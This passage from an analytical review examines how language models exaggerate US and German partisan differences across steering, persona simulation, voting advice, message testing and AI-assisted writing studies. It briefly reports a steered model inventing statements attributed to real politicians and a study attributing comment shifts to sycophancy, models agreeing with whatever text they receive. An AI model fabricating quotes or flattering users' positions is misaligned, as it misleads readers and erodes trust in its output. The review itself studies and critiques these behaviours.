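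Tam then tested whether this direction affects what the model writes. While the model completed 150 political prompts, Tam pushed its internal numbers left or right along the direction, or removed their component along it. For "Medicare for All would", pushing left produced praise for a more equitable system, and pushing right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The model also invented statements and attributed them to real politicians and commentators.

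The effects in the published examples are less systematic and predictable than Tam says. Pushing the model left and pushing it right both produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. The leftward push also produced an invented warning from Barack Obama against adding justices to the Supreme Court. Removing the partisan part did not reliably produce neutral text either, as the model then called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that the model may store partisanship along several directions, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removes.

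The experiment shows that the model represents a difference between the parties, but not that it exaggerates this difference. A perfectly accurate model would also need to distinguish Republican text from Democratic text. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would leave it unchanged. The tweets came from politicians, so the probe's success in separating them cannot show how far apart the model places voters.

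Tam's method could still help test what causes the exaggeration. Researchers could weaken the partisan direction, ask the same model to place average Democratic and Republican voters, and compare its answers with a current survey. If the gap between the parties shrank towards the gap in the survey, and the model still placed the correct party further right on each issue, the direction would probably be contributing to the exaggeration.

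### Warning a model about stereotypes

People who notice that they are relying on a mental shortcut can often correct for it. Jeoung and colleagues tried to get the same effect from models with three kinds of prompt:

- **Warning:** a short explanation of how people overestimate traits that are more common in one group than in another, followed by the survey question.
- **Reasoning:** the survey question, with a request to give reasons for the answer.
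- **Feedback:** the question and the model's first answer, followed by the explanation from the warning and a request for a revised answer.

They measured the results with κ (kappa), which starts from the answer that is most distinctive of Republicans in the model's replies:

κ = (share of the model's Republican answers ÷ share of its Democratic answers) ÷ share of real Republicans who give that answer

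The table shows each model's average over the ten political topics. Higher values are supposed to mean more stereotyping. The same calculation for real survey respondents gives 17.8.

| Model | No remedy | Warning | Reasoning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
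| Qwen2.5 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Jeoung and colleagues conclude that the prompts can partly reduce stereotyping. GPT-4's improvement in κ looks very large, but κ also depends on how many times they asked each question.

The calculation adds one to the count of every possible answer to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a model puts Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs and never puts Democrats there. The ratio is then (20 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1), or 21. With only five runs and the same answers, the ratio is (5 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1), or 6. κ falls by more than 70% because there are fewer runs, even though the model has not changed.

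GPT-4's results on the ideology question fit this almost perfectly. About 37% of real Republicans place themselves at 6, and 21 ÷ 0.37 is about 57, while 6 ÷ 0.37 is about 16. The published values are 56.65 without a remedy and 16.18 with the warning. Six other topics show the same pattern:

| Topic | κ without a remedy | κ with the warning | κ expected from five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
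| Liberal–conservative | 56.65 | 16.18 | 16.19 |
| Rights of the accused | 111.65 | 31.90 | 31.90 |
| Government services | 110.58 | 31.59 | 31.59 |
| Health insurance | 112.33 | 32.09 | 32.09 |
| Defense spending | 113.48 | 34.04 | 34.04 |
| Guaranteed jobs | 85.22 | 25.56 | 25.57 |
| Aid to Black Americans | 106.46 | 33.62 | 33.62 |

The last column assumes that GPT-4 kept giving its most common original answer. On the last three topics, one or two of the original 20 answers had differed, and the calculation allows for this. Jeoung and colleagues report 20 repetitions and give no separate number for the remedy prompts, so the five runs are inferred from the figures. But seven matches this close are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the inference is right, GPT-4 placed Republicans exactly where it had before on all seven topics, despite the warning.

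On the other three topics (women's role, urban unrest and abortion), κ fell further than the smaller number of runs can explain, so the warning probably changed some answers there. The reasoning prompt looks even less effective. Going from 20 unanimous runs to five would by itself lower GPT-4's average from 114.7 to about 32.8, close to its average of 32.7 with the reasoning prompt.

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 fit the same explanation. Their κ was already about 11 without any remedy, roughly what a single answer per party would produce, and the prompts did not consistently lower it. If the researchers ran these two models equally few times in every condition, there would have been no artificial drop.

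κ also has a more basic problem, which is that it can fall when a placement gets worse. Llama 2 originally put Republicans at 5 on ideology, close to their real average of 5.11, and its κ was 83.63. With the feedback prompt, κ fell to 16.18, the value that five answers of 6 would produce. Llama 2 had apparently moved Republicans too far to the right, and κ recorded this as a large improvement.

GPT-4 seems to have done the opposite. Its κ for ideology with the feedback prompt was 23.89, which is consistent with five answers of 5. If so, the feedback prompt corrected nearly all of GPT-4's exaggeration on this question, yet it ranks below the warning on κ, even though the warning appears to have changed nothing. On defense spending, GPT-4's κ is again consistent with its answers moving from 6 to 5, towards the real average of 4.69.

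Feedback may therefore help GPT-4 on some topics, but asking for a revision can also make an answer more extreme, as it did with Llama 2. A fair test would use the same number of runs for every prompt and compare the placements themselves with a survey.

### Variety that comes from noise

Researchers often try to make simulated partisans less uniform by raising the temperature or telling the model to avoid party stereotypes. Bang and colleagues found that on Qwen these methods worked mainly by making each persona's answers more random.

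At a higher temperature, Qwen's personas, when asked twice, were only 34% as consistent as real people were over ten days. With instructions to be diverse, they were 42% to 44% as consistent. Across all the standard remedies, including written backstories, the figure ranged from 33% to 59%.

Random answers make a simulated sample look more realistic because they weaken the correlations between issues:

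measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B)

If personas' views on two issues correlate at 0.60 and each answer has a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.30. That could match the human figure even though the correlation between the personas' underlying views is twice as high. When the researchers made Qwen's personas answer consistently, the improvement disappeared.

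The noise would also mislead anyone using the personas to study changes of opinion. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over the ten days. Qwen's personas with the standard remedies did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, although nothing had happened between the two answers.

Diversity instructions reduce the exaggerated party gap. Before any statistical adjustment, the gap on the policy survey fell from 1.84 to 1.51 times the human gap for Qwen, from 1.76 to 1.33 for Gemma and from 2.23 to 1.65 for GPT-6.1-Sol. The spread within each party, which was already too small, also shrank. The models seem to have moved whole parties towards the centre instead of making their members differ more. Noise isn't the problem with every model, since Gemma's personas stayed about 90% as consistent as people after the same instruction.

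### Personas with lasting disagreements

Real partisans disagree with their party, and these disagreements mostly last from one week to the next. Bang and colleagues try to reproduce this pattern in four steps with their remedy, latent-predisposition personas.

1. **Write the persona.** Like an ordinary persona, each one starts with a real respondent's demographic facts, party and ideology. The researchers then add invented traits at random. A quarter of the personas follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do. Each persona also cares a little, somewhat or very much about six values, such as tradition and personal success. Finally, the prompt may state that the person is more liberal or more conservative on an issue than others who share their politics.
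2. **Read the answer probabilities.** The researchers record the probability of each permitted answer, as they do for ordinary personas.
3. **Make the answers more consistent.** They raise each probability to the power of about 6.7 and rescale the results to add up to 100%. An answer with a probability of 50%, against 30% and 20% for two others, would end up at about 97%.
4. **Match real totals.** They adjust the answers so that the overall shares, or the shares within each party, agree with a survey.

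Personas who rarely follow politics differ from their party most often, which fits Converse's argument that mainly politically engaged people have consistent ideologies. On any given issue, a persona with low engagement has about an 81% chance of differing from others who share its politics. The chance is 52% for moderately engaged personas, and highly engaged personas have no stated disagreements.

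Bang and colleagues compared the correlations between all the survey questions with the human ones and treated the difference as error. On the policy survey, Qwen's new personas had an error of 1.68, while two groups of real people differed by 1.10. The personas were also 95% as consistent as people. The best of the other kinds of persona had an error of 2.15 once the researchers made it about as consistent. With consistency held equal, the new personas had the lowest error for both open models on all three surveys, although the margin was narrow in one of the six comparisons.

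Much of the improvement came from the stated disagreements. Without them, the error rose to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma. Replacing the invented political traits with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10, so the longer prompt does not explain the improvement.

The method is less useful for finding out how far apart the parties are. In its main version, the last step takes each party's answers from a real survey, so the simulated party gap is right because the researchers supplied it. They also tested a version that uses only the public's overall answers. This table gives the resulting party gap as a multiple of the human one:

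| Survey and model | Ordinary persona | Latent-predisposition persona |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| GSS, Qwen | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| Spending, Qwen | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| Policy, Gemma | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| GSS, Gemma | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| Spending, Gemma | 1.78 | 0.83 |

On the policy survey, which the researchers had used to choose the new personas' settings, these personas come much closer to the real gap between the parties. On the other two surveys, they make the parties look too similar, and on the GSS, Qwen's ordinary personas were more accurate. The method can evidently overcorrect when it isn't given the parties' real answers.

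The new personas also worked less well on GPT-6.1-Sol. After the researchers matched the answers to each party's totals, their error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for ordinary personas with a diversity instruction. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each stated disagreement to every question on that subject, which made answers within a subject too consistent. When the prompt stated disagreements on only three of five subjects, Qwen's correlations involving the other two were no better than with ordinary personas.

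The personas also still overreact to news. In an experiment, reading differently framed stories moved people's opinions on the relevant issue by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's ordinary personas moved by 0.64 before any adjustment, and the new ones by 0.39.

### Real interviews and real answers

The invented disagreements make a simulated group more varied, but they don't give the model any information about a particular person's views. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected that information from 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each person about their life and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later.

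In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 GSS questions. Park and colleagues kept the answer to each target question out of the prompt and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

| Information in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts, including political orientation | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
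| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. A demographic profile therefore gave the model almost no useful information about the individual, even though it included political orientation.

The study measured how strongly people's attitudes line up with their ideology, which is close to the party gap, though it did not report the gap itself. The demographic personas made this link too strong, and combining interviews with survey answers removed 60% of the excess. The combination also removed 60% of the excess correlation between questions and recovered 57% of the missing variety. These measures were not in the original registered plan, but the similar improvements across them suggest that a good part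 of the stereotyping comes from giving the model too little information about the person.

Some of the exaggeration remains even with two hours of interview, however, and the interviews did not improve predictions of how people behave in economic games. Training an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions removed more of the exaggeration, cutting the typical distortion by 69%.

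Interviews are expensive, and researchers can only simulate the people they have interviewed. Berdoz and colleagues instead trained models on people's survey answers, rewarding the models for matching them. For American respondents, their best method worked much better than only putting the person's answers in the prompt, which did worse than random guessing. Models trained to imitate Swiss candidates tended to end up closer to the political centre than the real candidates, so using personal data can replace exaggeration with a different error.

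### Stating percentages

A much easier remedy is to ask the model to estimate a group's answers instead of playing a member of it. Meister and colleagues compared asking models what percentage of a group would choose each answer with having them imitate the group. The groups included Democrats and Republicans, and others defined by gender, race and country. The questions covered politics, culture and interest in books.

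They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution:

error = ½ × the sum of |real share − model's share| over all answers

GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.278 when it wrote out 30 individual answers. The error rose to 0.550 when it was calculated from the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to each answer, which is worse than the 0.363 from assuming that every answer is equally common. Many simulations of partisans draw single answers from such probabilities, so part of their error may come from the method rather than from what the model has learned.

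The comparison with 30 written answers is slightly unfair, because even a perfect simulator would have an error of 0.115 with so few. This doesn't affect the 0.550. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same advantage for stated percentages in most of the general-purpose models it tested. Models trained specifically on human behaviour were the main exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating groups and last at describing them.

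Asking a model to state percentages might also reduce the exaggeration in party placements. Human partisans seem to judge the average member of each party fairly accurately when researchers ask them about the whole range of opinion. A model could likewise estimate the share of Republicans at each point of the ideology scale, and researchers could calculate the average from those shares. Meister and colleagues report overall errors, but these don't show whether that average would be less exaggerated than a direct placement.

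Percentages for each question also don't show which opinions the same person holds. A model could correctly estimate that 30% of Republicans support one policy and 30% support another, but those figures wouldn't show whether the same people support both.

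## What the distortion does in use

The effects of an exaggerated picture of the parties depend on how people use it. Someone who chats with a simulated opponent may get a wrong idea of what the other party's average supporter thinks. A campaign that tests a message on simulated voters may wrongly predict who will change their mind. In some uses, a model that exaggerates still helps because its users started with an even more exaggerated picture.

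### Talking to a simulated opponent

Many partisans avoid political conversations with the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Benjamin Lira Luttges and three colleagues tested whether a chatbot that answers as a member of the other party could stand in for a real member. They ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans. In the table, warmth is a rating of the other party's members from 0 to 100.

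| Study | Participants | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 608, both parties | Weighed a three-minute talk with an opponent against time spent reflecting on their own death | 9.65 minutes of reflection seemed as unpleasant as talking to a person, 5.06 as talking to a bot |
| 2 | 500, both parties | Talked to an opposing bot for ten minutes about the environment | Guesses about the other party became 0.39 points more accurate and warmth rose by 4.3 |
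| 3 | 679 Democrats | Spent ten minutes with a Republican bot, a bot that argued about cats and dogs, or a video game | Warmth was 29.2 after the Republican bot, 17.0 after the pets bot and 17.1 after the game |
| 4 | 1,069, both parties | Talked for five minutes to an opposing bot about immigration, or to the pets bot | 67% then chose a conversation with a real opponent, compared with 61% after the pets bot |
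| 5 | 1,104 Democrats | Talked for five minutes to a Republican bot about the environment, or to the pets bot | Warmth was 9.75 points higher straight afterwards and 1.03 points higher a week later |

In the first result, the medians were close, at 3.38 minutes for a person and 3.00 for a bot, so the large difference between the averages comes from a minority who strongly dislike the idea of talking to a real opponent.

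The second study shows the effects of exaggeration. Participants rated their agreement with six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including one about accepting inconvenience for the sake of the environment. They also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers then put the same statements to the bots, which ran on GPT-4o and had no instructions about what Democrats or Republicans believe.

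| | Own average | The other party's guess | The bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

The two bots were 1.49 points apart, about 3.5 times the real party gap of 0.42. But the Republican bot was still more accurate than Democrats' guesses about Republicans. The average Republican mildly agreed with these statements. The bot was close to neutral, which was off by 0.65 points, while Democrats guessed on average that Republicans disagreed, which was off by 1.57.

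Suppose a person moves part of the way from their own guess towards the bot's position:

new guess = old guess + w × (bot's position − old guess)

Here w is the share of the distance that the person moves, and the table uses a w of one half. The first and third rows use the real average guesses, and the other two describe imaginary people who knew more.

| Who is guessing | True average | Old guess | Bot | New guess | Old error | New error |
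|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 | 2.62 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Well-informed Democrat | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.08 | 3.34 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Average Republican | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.27 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Well-informed Republican | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.58 | 4.39 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The bot's answer falls between the average Democrat's guess and the truth, so it helps the average Democrat. But it misleads well-informed Democrats, whose guesses are already closer to the truth than the bot's answer.

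In the experiment, the average error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 points among Democrats and from 0.70 to 0.54 among Republicans. Republicans improved even though the Democratic bot was 0.43 points off and their own average guess was only 0.19 points off. Individual Republicans guessed both too high and too low, and these errors partly cancelled in the average, so the bot was more accurate than many of them were individually. These averages don't show how many well-informed participants became less accurate.

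The study measured the gain in accuracy without a comparison group. Everyone talked to an opposing bot and then answered the same questions again, so some people may have improved just by reconsidering. The benchmark is also uncertain because it comes from online participants who rated themselves on admirable qualities such as environmental responsibility. If the Republicans among them rated themselves too highly, the bot was closer to the truth than it appears.

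The evidence on warmth is stronger, because two of the three studies with randomly assigned comparison groups measured it. The third study's result calls for caution because it kept 198 people in the Republican-bot group, compared with 244 and 237 in the other two. If the researchers split their 753 recruits evenly, about 53 of the 74 people they excluded were in the Republican-bot group. They excluded people for reasons such as repeatedly switching browser tabs during the task, so that group may have lost more of its bored or irritated participants, which could have inflated the difference in warmth. The fifth study had more even groups and also measured warmth before the conversation, and it found a similar immediate effect.

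Lira Luttges and colleagues think the bots worked mainly by giving people information that contradicted their stereotypes. They had GPT-5.4-mini rate 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5 for such information. The party bots averaged 2.83 and the pets bot 1.33. But the researchers had told the model to give a 1 to any bot that didn't represent a social group, so the pets bot had almost no chance of scoring higher. In the second study, Democrats whose guesses improved more also warmed more. Republicans warmed by about 3.5 points, but how much they warmed was unrelated to how much their guesses improved. Corrected beliefs therefore explain at most part of the warming.

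The bots also seem to have been milder in conversation than in their survey answers. The researchers coded 46% of the party bots' messages as contradicting a party stereotype and only 1.5% as reinforcing one. For instance, when a Democrat raised environmental policy, a Republican bot replied that protecting the environment mattered but had to be balanced against jobs and growth.

The fourth and fifth studies used a different model, GPT-5.2-mini, and a different prompt, designed to make the partisan bot agreeable. It told the bot to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit its own side's mistakes and emphasise shared values. The exaggeration scores above come from the simpler prompt, so the findings about real conversations and lasting warmth can't show how an exaggerated partisan would affect people.

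Most of the warmth disappeared within a week. Of the 1,104 participants in the fifth study, 924 returned. In the planned analysis, the difference was 1.03 points, about a tenth of the original effect. The 95% interval ran from −0.41 to 2.47, so the true difference could be zero. An analysis of ranks, which is better suited to the many ratings near zero, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. When the researchers combined this follow-up with one from the third study, they found a small remaining effect, mostly among the more extreme half of partisans.

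The shifted average is the main error to check in a bot like this. Before launch, its operator can ask it questions from a current survey and compare its answers with those of real party members, separately for each topic it will discuss. The operator also needs to know what the intended users already believe about the party, because a Republican bot that is 0.65 points off will help an audience that is 1.57 points off and mislead one that is 0.2 points off in the same direction.

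Even a bot that matched the average Republican exactly would not show users how much Republicans disagree with one another, which may be what partisans misjudge most. Users would probably learn more from several bots, each with views taken from a different survey respondent, than from one "typical" opponent.

### Voting advice

A voting advice application asks people about policy and tells them which party agrees with them most. Chatbots can attempt the same task and may reach people who would never look for a dedicated website. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested this with 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election.

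The voters had placed themselves on three 11-point scales, about taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers, without details such as age and education, and asked which party each person should vote for. They describe the advice as based on policy views alone, but their list of the data's columns includes each person's actual vote, so Gemini may have seen it.

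Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, to 29% of them. Just under 15% had reported voting for it. That comparison is unfair to the model, because people choose a party for many reasons besides these three issues, and some AfD voters may not have admitted their choice in the survey. A fairer comparison applies a fixed formula to the same answers:

agreement with a party = −(the sum over issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

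A score of zero means perfect agreement, and lower scores mean more disagreement. With party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, the formula recommended the AfD to 19% of voters, so Gemini's excess over the formula is about 10 percentage points rather than 14. Gemini recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party, to under 2% of voters, compared with 5% for the formula.

When Gemini recommended a different party from the formula, it usually chose one on the same side of politics. Its extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-market FDP. It recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the people the formula matched with Die Linke. This resembles the finding that models order parties more accurately than they estimate the distances between them.

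A wrong distance can produce a wrong recommendation. A voter might stand at 9 on immigration, where 11 is the most restrictive position, and give the issue an importance of 5. If a centre-right party stands at 8 and a far-right party at 11, their scores are −5 and −10, so the centre-right party is the better match. But if a model places the centre-right party at 6, that party's score falls to −15 and the far-right party becomes the better match, even though the model placed the far-right party correctly.

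Atkinson and Saproza mention this as a possible cause. Gemini may instead favour the party that pushes hardest in the voter's direction over the one nearest the voter. That would resemble the stereotyping that Bordalo and colleagues describe, since restricting immigration is the position that most distinguishes the AfD, and a model might go straight from a position to the party most strongly associated with it. The AfD may also appear more often in the training text. The experiment cannot separate these causes because Gemini was never asked where the parties stand.

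Just over half of the voters would have moved to a party closer to them on the three issues if they had followed Gemini's advice. About a third had already voted for the party it recommended, and just over 12% would have ended up with a worse match. As with the simulated opponents, imperfect advice helped most when people started far from the right answer. The average gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

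But these gains count only the issues that Gemini saw, while the real votes also reflected everything else, so almost any sensible use of the three answers should beat real votes on this measure. Gemini missed the best match for 32% of voters, which is more informative than the gains. Unlike in ordinary use, Gemini also received files of 20 voters at a time, with their views already turned into numbers.

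A model can do better when it is given the party's own statement. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 short passages explaining where German and Dutch parties stood before their 2025 elections, then asked about those positions. Three smaller models judged whether the replies were faithful to the passage, impartial and suitably confident. The German results averaged 97% with a clear passage, 86% with the relevant passage missing, 85% with a vague passage and 80% with two contradictory passages.

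In one condition, the researchers replaced a party's position with that of an ideologically distant party. The scores stayed within about one point of those for the correct passages. The models' answers therefore mostly followed the text they were given, even when it conflicted with the party's reputation.

Reputation mattered more when the text gave no answer. When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the information was missing but often answered from memory. When they did, Claude gave the party's real position 93% of the time and Qwen 79%. Those figures could fall if a party changes its policy after a model's training ends.

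The models also made party language milder than the original. In Germany, they softened the AfD's language most, and hiding party names reduced the softening. In the Dutch results, the overall ranking of models and difficulties was similar, but hiding names did not have the same effect on softening. These findings are less reliable than the rest of the study because the judges disagreed more about softening than about other kinds of bias. The researchers had also made some of the language stronger when preparing the passages, so a model that toned it down may have moved closer to the party's original wording.

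For voting advice, the error to look for is a misplaced party. A provider can enter each party's official answers as if they came from a voter and check whether the system recommends that party. It can also compare each party's share of recommendations with the share it gets from a published formula. A safer design would use the formula to choose the party and the model only to explain the issues, with the party's own documents in the prompt.

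### Testing messages and predicting votes

Newsrooms and campaigns can test a text on simulated partisans before real readers see it, but the simulated readers may change their minds when real ones wouldn't. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Faisal Feroz and Jonas Kunst ran two experiments with real readers and simulated copies of them.

The experiments used ten headlines with short summaries from the opinion section of MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism" of it. In the second, the model reframed the whole headline, for example by presenting an accusation as something critics believe. Each reader saw a mix of original and rewritten headlines.

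The table shows how much rewriting changed Republicans' ratings. The bias scale runs from 0 to 6 and the others from 1 to 7. The model o3-mini also simulated the readers.

| Rating | Milder words, real readers | Milder words, simulated | Reframing, real readers | Reframing, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
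| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |

None of the changes in the second column is distinguishable from zero. An editor relying on the simulation would have adopted a rewrite with no detectable effect. The reframed headlines did improve real Republicans' ratings, but the simulation exaggerated the improvement by about half for trust and by roughly three times for the other two ratings. It correctly favoured reframing over milder words, so it was better at ranking the two methods than at predicting whether either would work.

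Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also predicted that milder words would help, so the mistake doesn't come only from o3-mini's bias toward its own edits.

The simulated answers also varied too little, which made the wrong result look very certain. With 176 readers in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of milder words on trust ran from −0.07 to 0.17 for real readers and from 0.23 to 0.32 for simulated ones. An interval that narrow would normally require about seven times as many real readers.

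All six models predicted that reframing would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side. Real readers showed no such pattern, and those with little trust in the media responded most. Three of the models also predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines, but real liberals found them slightly more trustworthy. The models seem to treat party loyalty as the main influence on how people read the news, when other things matter more. For example, real Republicans gave much higher trust ratings to headlines on topics they had recently seen in the news. The simulated readers' ratings barely rose with familiarity, although the prompts included how familiar each real reader was with the topic.

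However, party stereotypes can't explain all of the overreaction. Feroz and Kunst cite a study that repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models, which reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but generally made them too large.

Anyone who tests messages on simulated readers should include one that real people have already ignored. If the simulated readers respond to it, their response to a new message isn't good evidence that real people will respond. A small trial with real readers can then estimate the size of the effect, which the simulation gets wrong more often than the direction.

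The lost variety matters most in synthetic polls that ask personas how they will vote. Missing defectors hardly affected the national total in the simulation by Sun and colleagues, but defections in the two directions won't always cancel out. Suppose 55% of a district's voters are Republicans and 45% are Democrats, and 12% of the Republicans but only 2% of the Democrats vote for the other side. The Republican candidate loses with 49.3%, but a simulation without defectors would predict a win with 55%. The error is largest in races where an unusual candidate attracts the other party's voters.

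Atkinson and Saproza describe an earlier test of this kind in Germany by von der Heyde and colleagues. GPT-3.5 predicted people's votes in the 2017 election from their social background, left–right position and party identification. It relied heavily on party identification and overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke. Gemini recommended Die Linke too rarely. The tasks were different, but the opposite errors on Die Linke suggest that a pollster can't correct every model by subtracting a few points from the same party.

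The US midterm elections of November 2026 allow a fair test of any synthetic poll published before the vote, because the model can't have seen the results. The pollster should compare the poll's numbers of defectors and independents with the real ones, as well as the totals. Comparing the poll with a simple forecast in which every partisan votes for their own party's candidate would show whether the language model added anything.

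### Comments written with AI help

People also use chatbots to write about politics. If a model exaggerates each party's positions, it might make a conservative's comment more conservative than its author intended, and a liberal's more liberal. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for changes on Reddit's largest political forum after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

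The researchers compared the three months before and after the release with the same months a year earlier, using about 6.9 million posts and comments. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by its use of phrases that one party's members of Congress had favoured in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. After the release, comments by liberals moved 0.003 further left and those by conservatives 0.003 further right, relative to the previous year. According to the researchers, this would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Such a small shift can have this effect only because most scores are very close together.

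The link to ChatGPT is much less certain than the shift. The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they ran comments through an older detector and treated the 30% that looked least human as AI-assisted. That rule labels 30% of comments as AI-assisted however many people used AI. If the researchers applied it to the whole sample, it also labelled comments from 2021, a year before ChatGPT existed. The label may mostly identify long and fluent writing.

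The comments labelled as AI-assisted tended to move towards the position of whatever they replied to. They became more partisan when replying to the author's own side and more moderate when replying to the other side. If the model were writing from a party stereotype, it would push a conservative author's replies to the right in both situations. The researchers attribute the pattern to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the text they receive. A simpler possibility is that a long reply repeats more of the original post's vocabulary, and the scoring method counts that as agreement.

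Comments also became slightly less toxic, including those that appeared to be written by people. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments may have changed how other people wrote. But the comparison period began just before the 2022 midterm elections, and arguments may have cooled after the campaign. When the researchers moved the supposed start date to the midterms, they found no similar polarization, which makes the election a less likely cause of the ideological shift.

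The provider of a writing assistant can run a much better test by collecting people's own drafts, asking the model to improve them, and having the writers judge whether the results still express their views. If the edited versions are further from the centre than the drafts, even when the model has no post to answer, a party stereotype becomes a more likely explanation.

### Correcting facts under a party label

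A model told to answer as a Republican might fact-check claims differently than it would with no assigned party. People may also judge the same correction differently if they think it came from a model aligned with the other party.

To test for the first problem, the operator of a fact-checking system can have the model judge the same claims with no assigned party, as a Democrat, and as a Republican, then compare each set of verdicts with the correct ones. The test should include both true and false claims that help each party, because a persona that rejects every claim helpful to the other party may look accurate if all those claims are false. Agreement with real partisans would be the wrong standard, because an accurate imitation of a partisan would include that partisan's factual mistakes.

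There is better evidence for the second problem. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief with GPT-4.1. Each person held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits people claim. The model was told to argue truthfully for the economists' position.

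Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger version also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| Milder warning | 0.93 |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 |

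The stronger warning reduced the model's effect by 28%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read the warning wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. The difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans was small enough to be due to chance.

An openly Republican bot could correct Democrats' beliefs about Republicans, while a suspected bias made ChatGPT less convincing, but the two had different tasks. A Republican is an obvious source on what Republicans think, whereas someone who gives economic advice is supposed to be neutral. A company that runs a fact-checking service should therefore measure whether each party's supporters trust the service, separately from whether its answers are correct.

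The US government requires the AI it buys to be politically neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which the White House announced in July 2025, and a December 2025 Reuters report that vendors would have to measure political bias in the products they sell to federal agencies. Whether such a requirement covers descriptions of partisans depends on what counts as bias. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic already run would not detect a model that exaggerated both parties' positions equally. To find that error, an agency would have to ask vendors where their models place Democratic and Republican voters and compare the answers with a recent survey.
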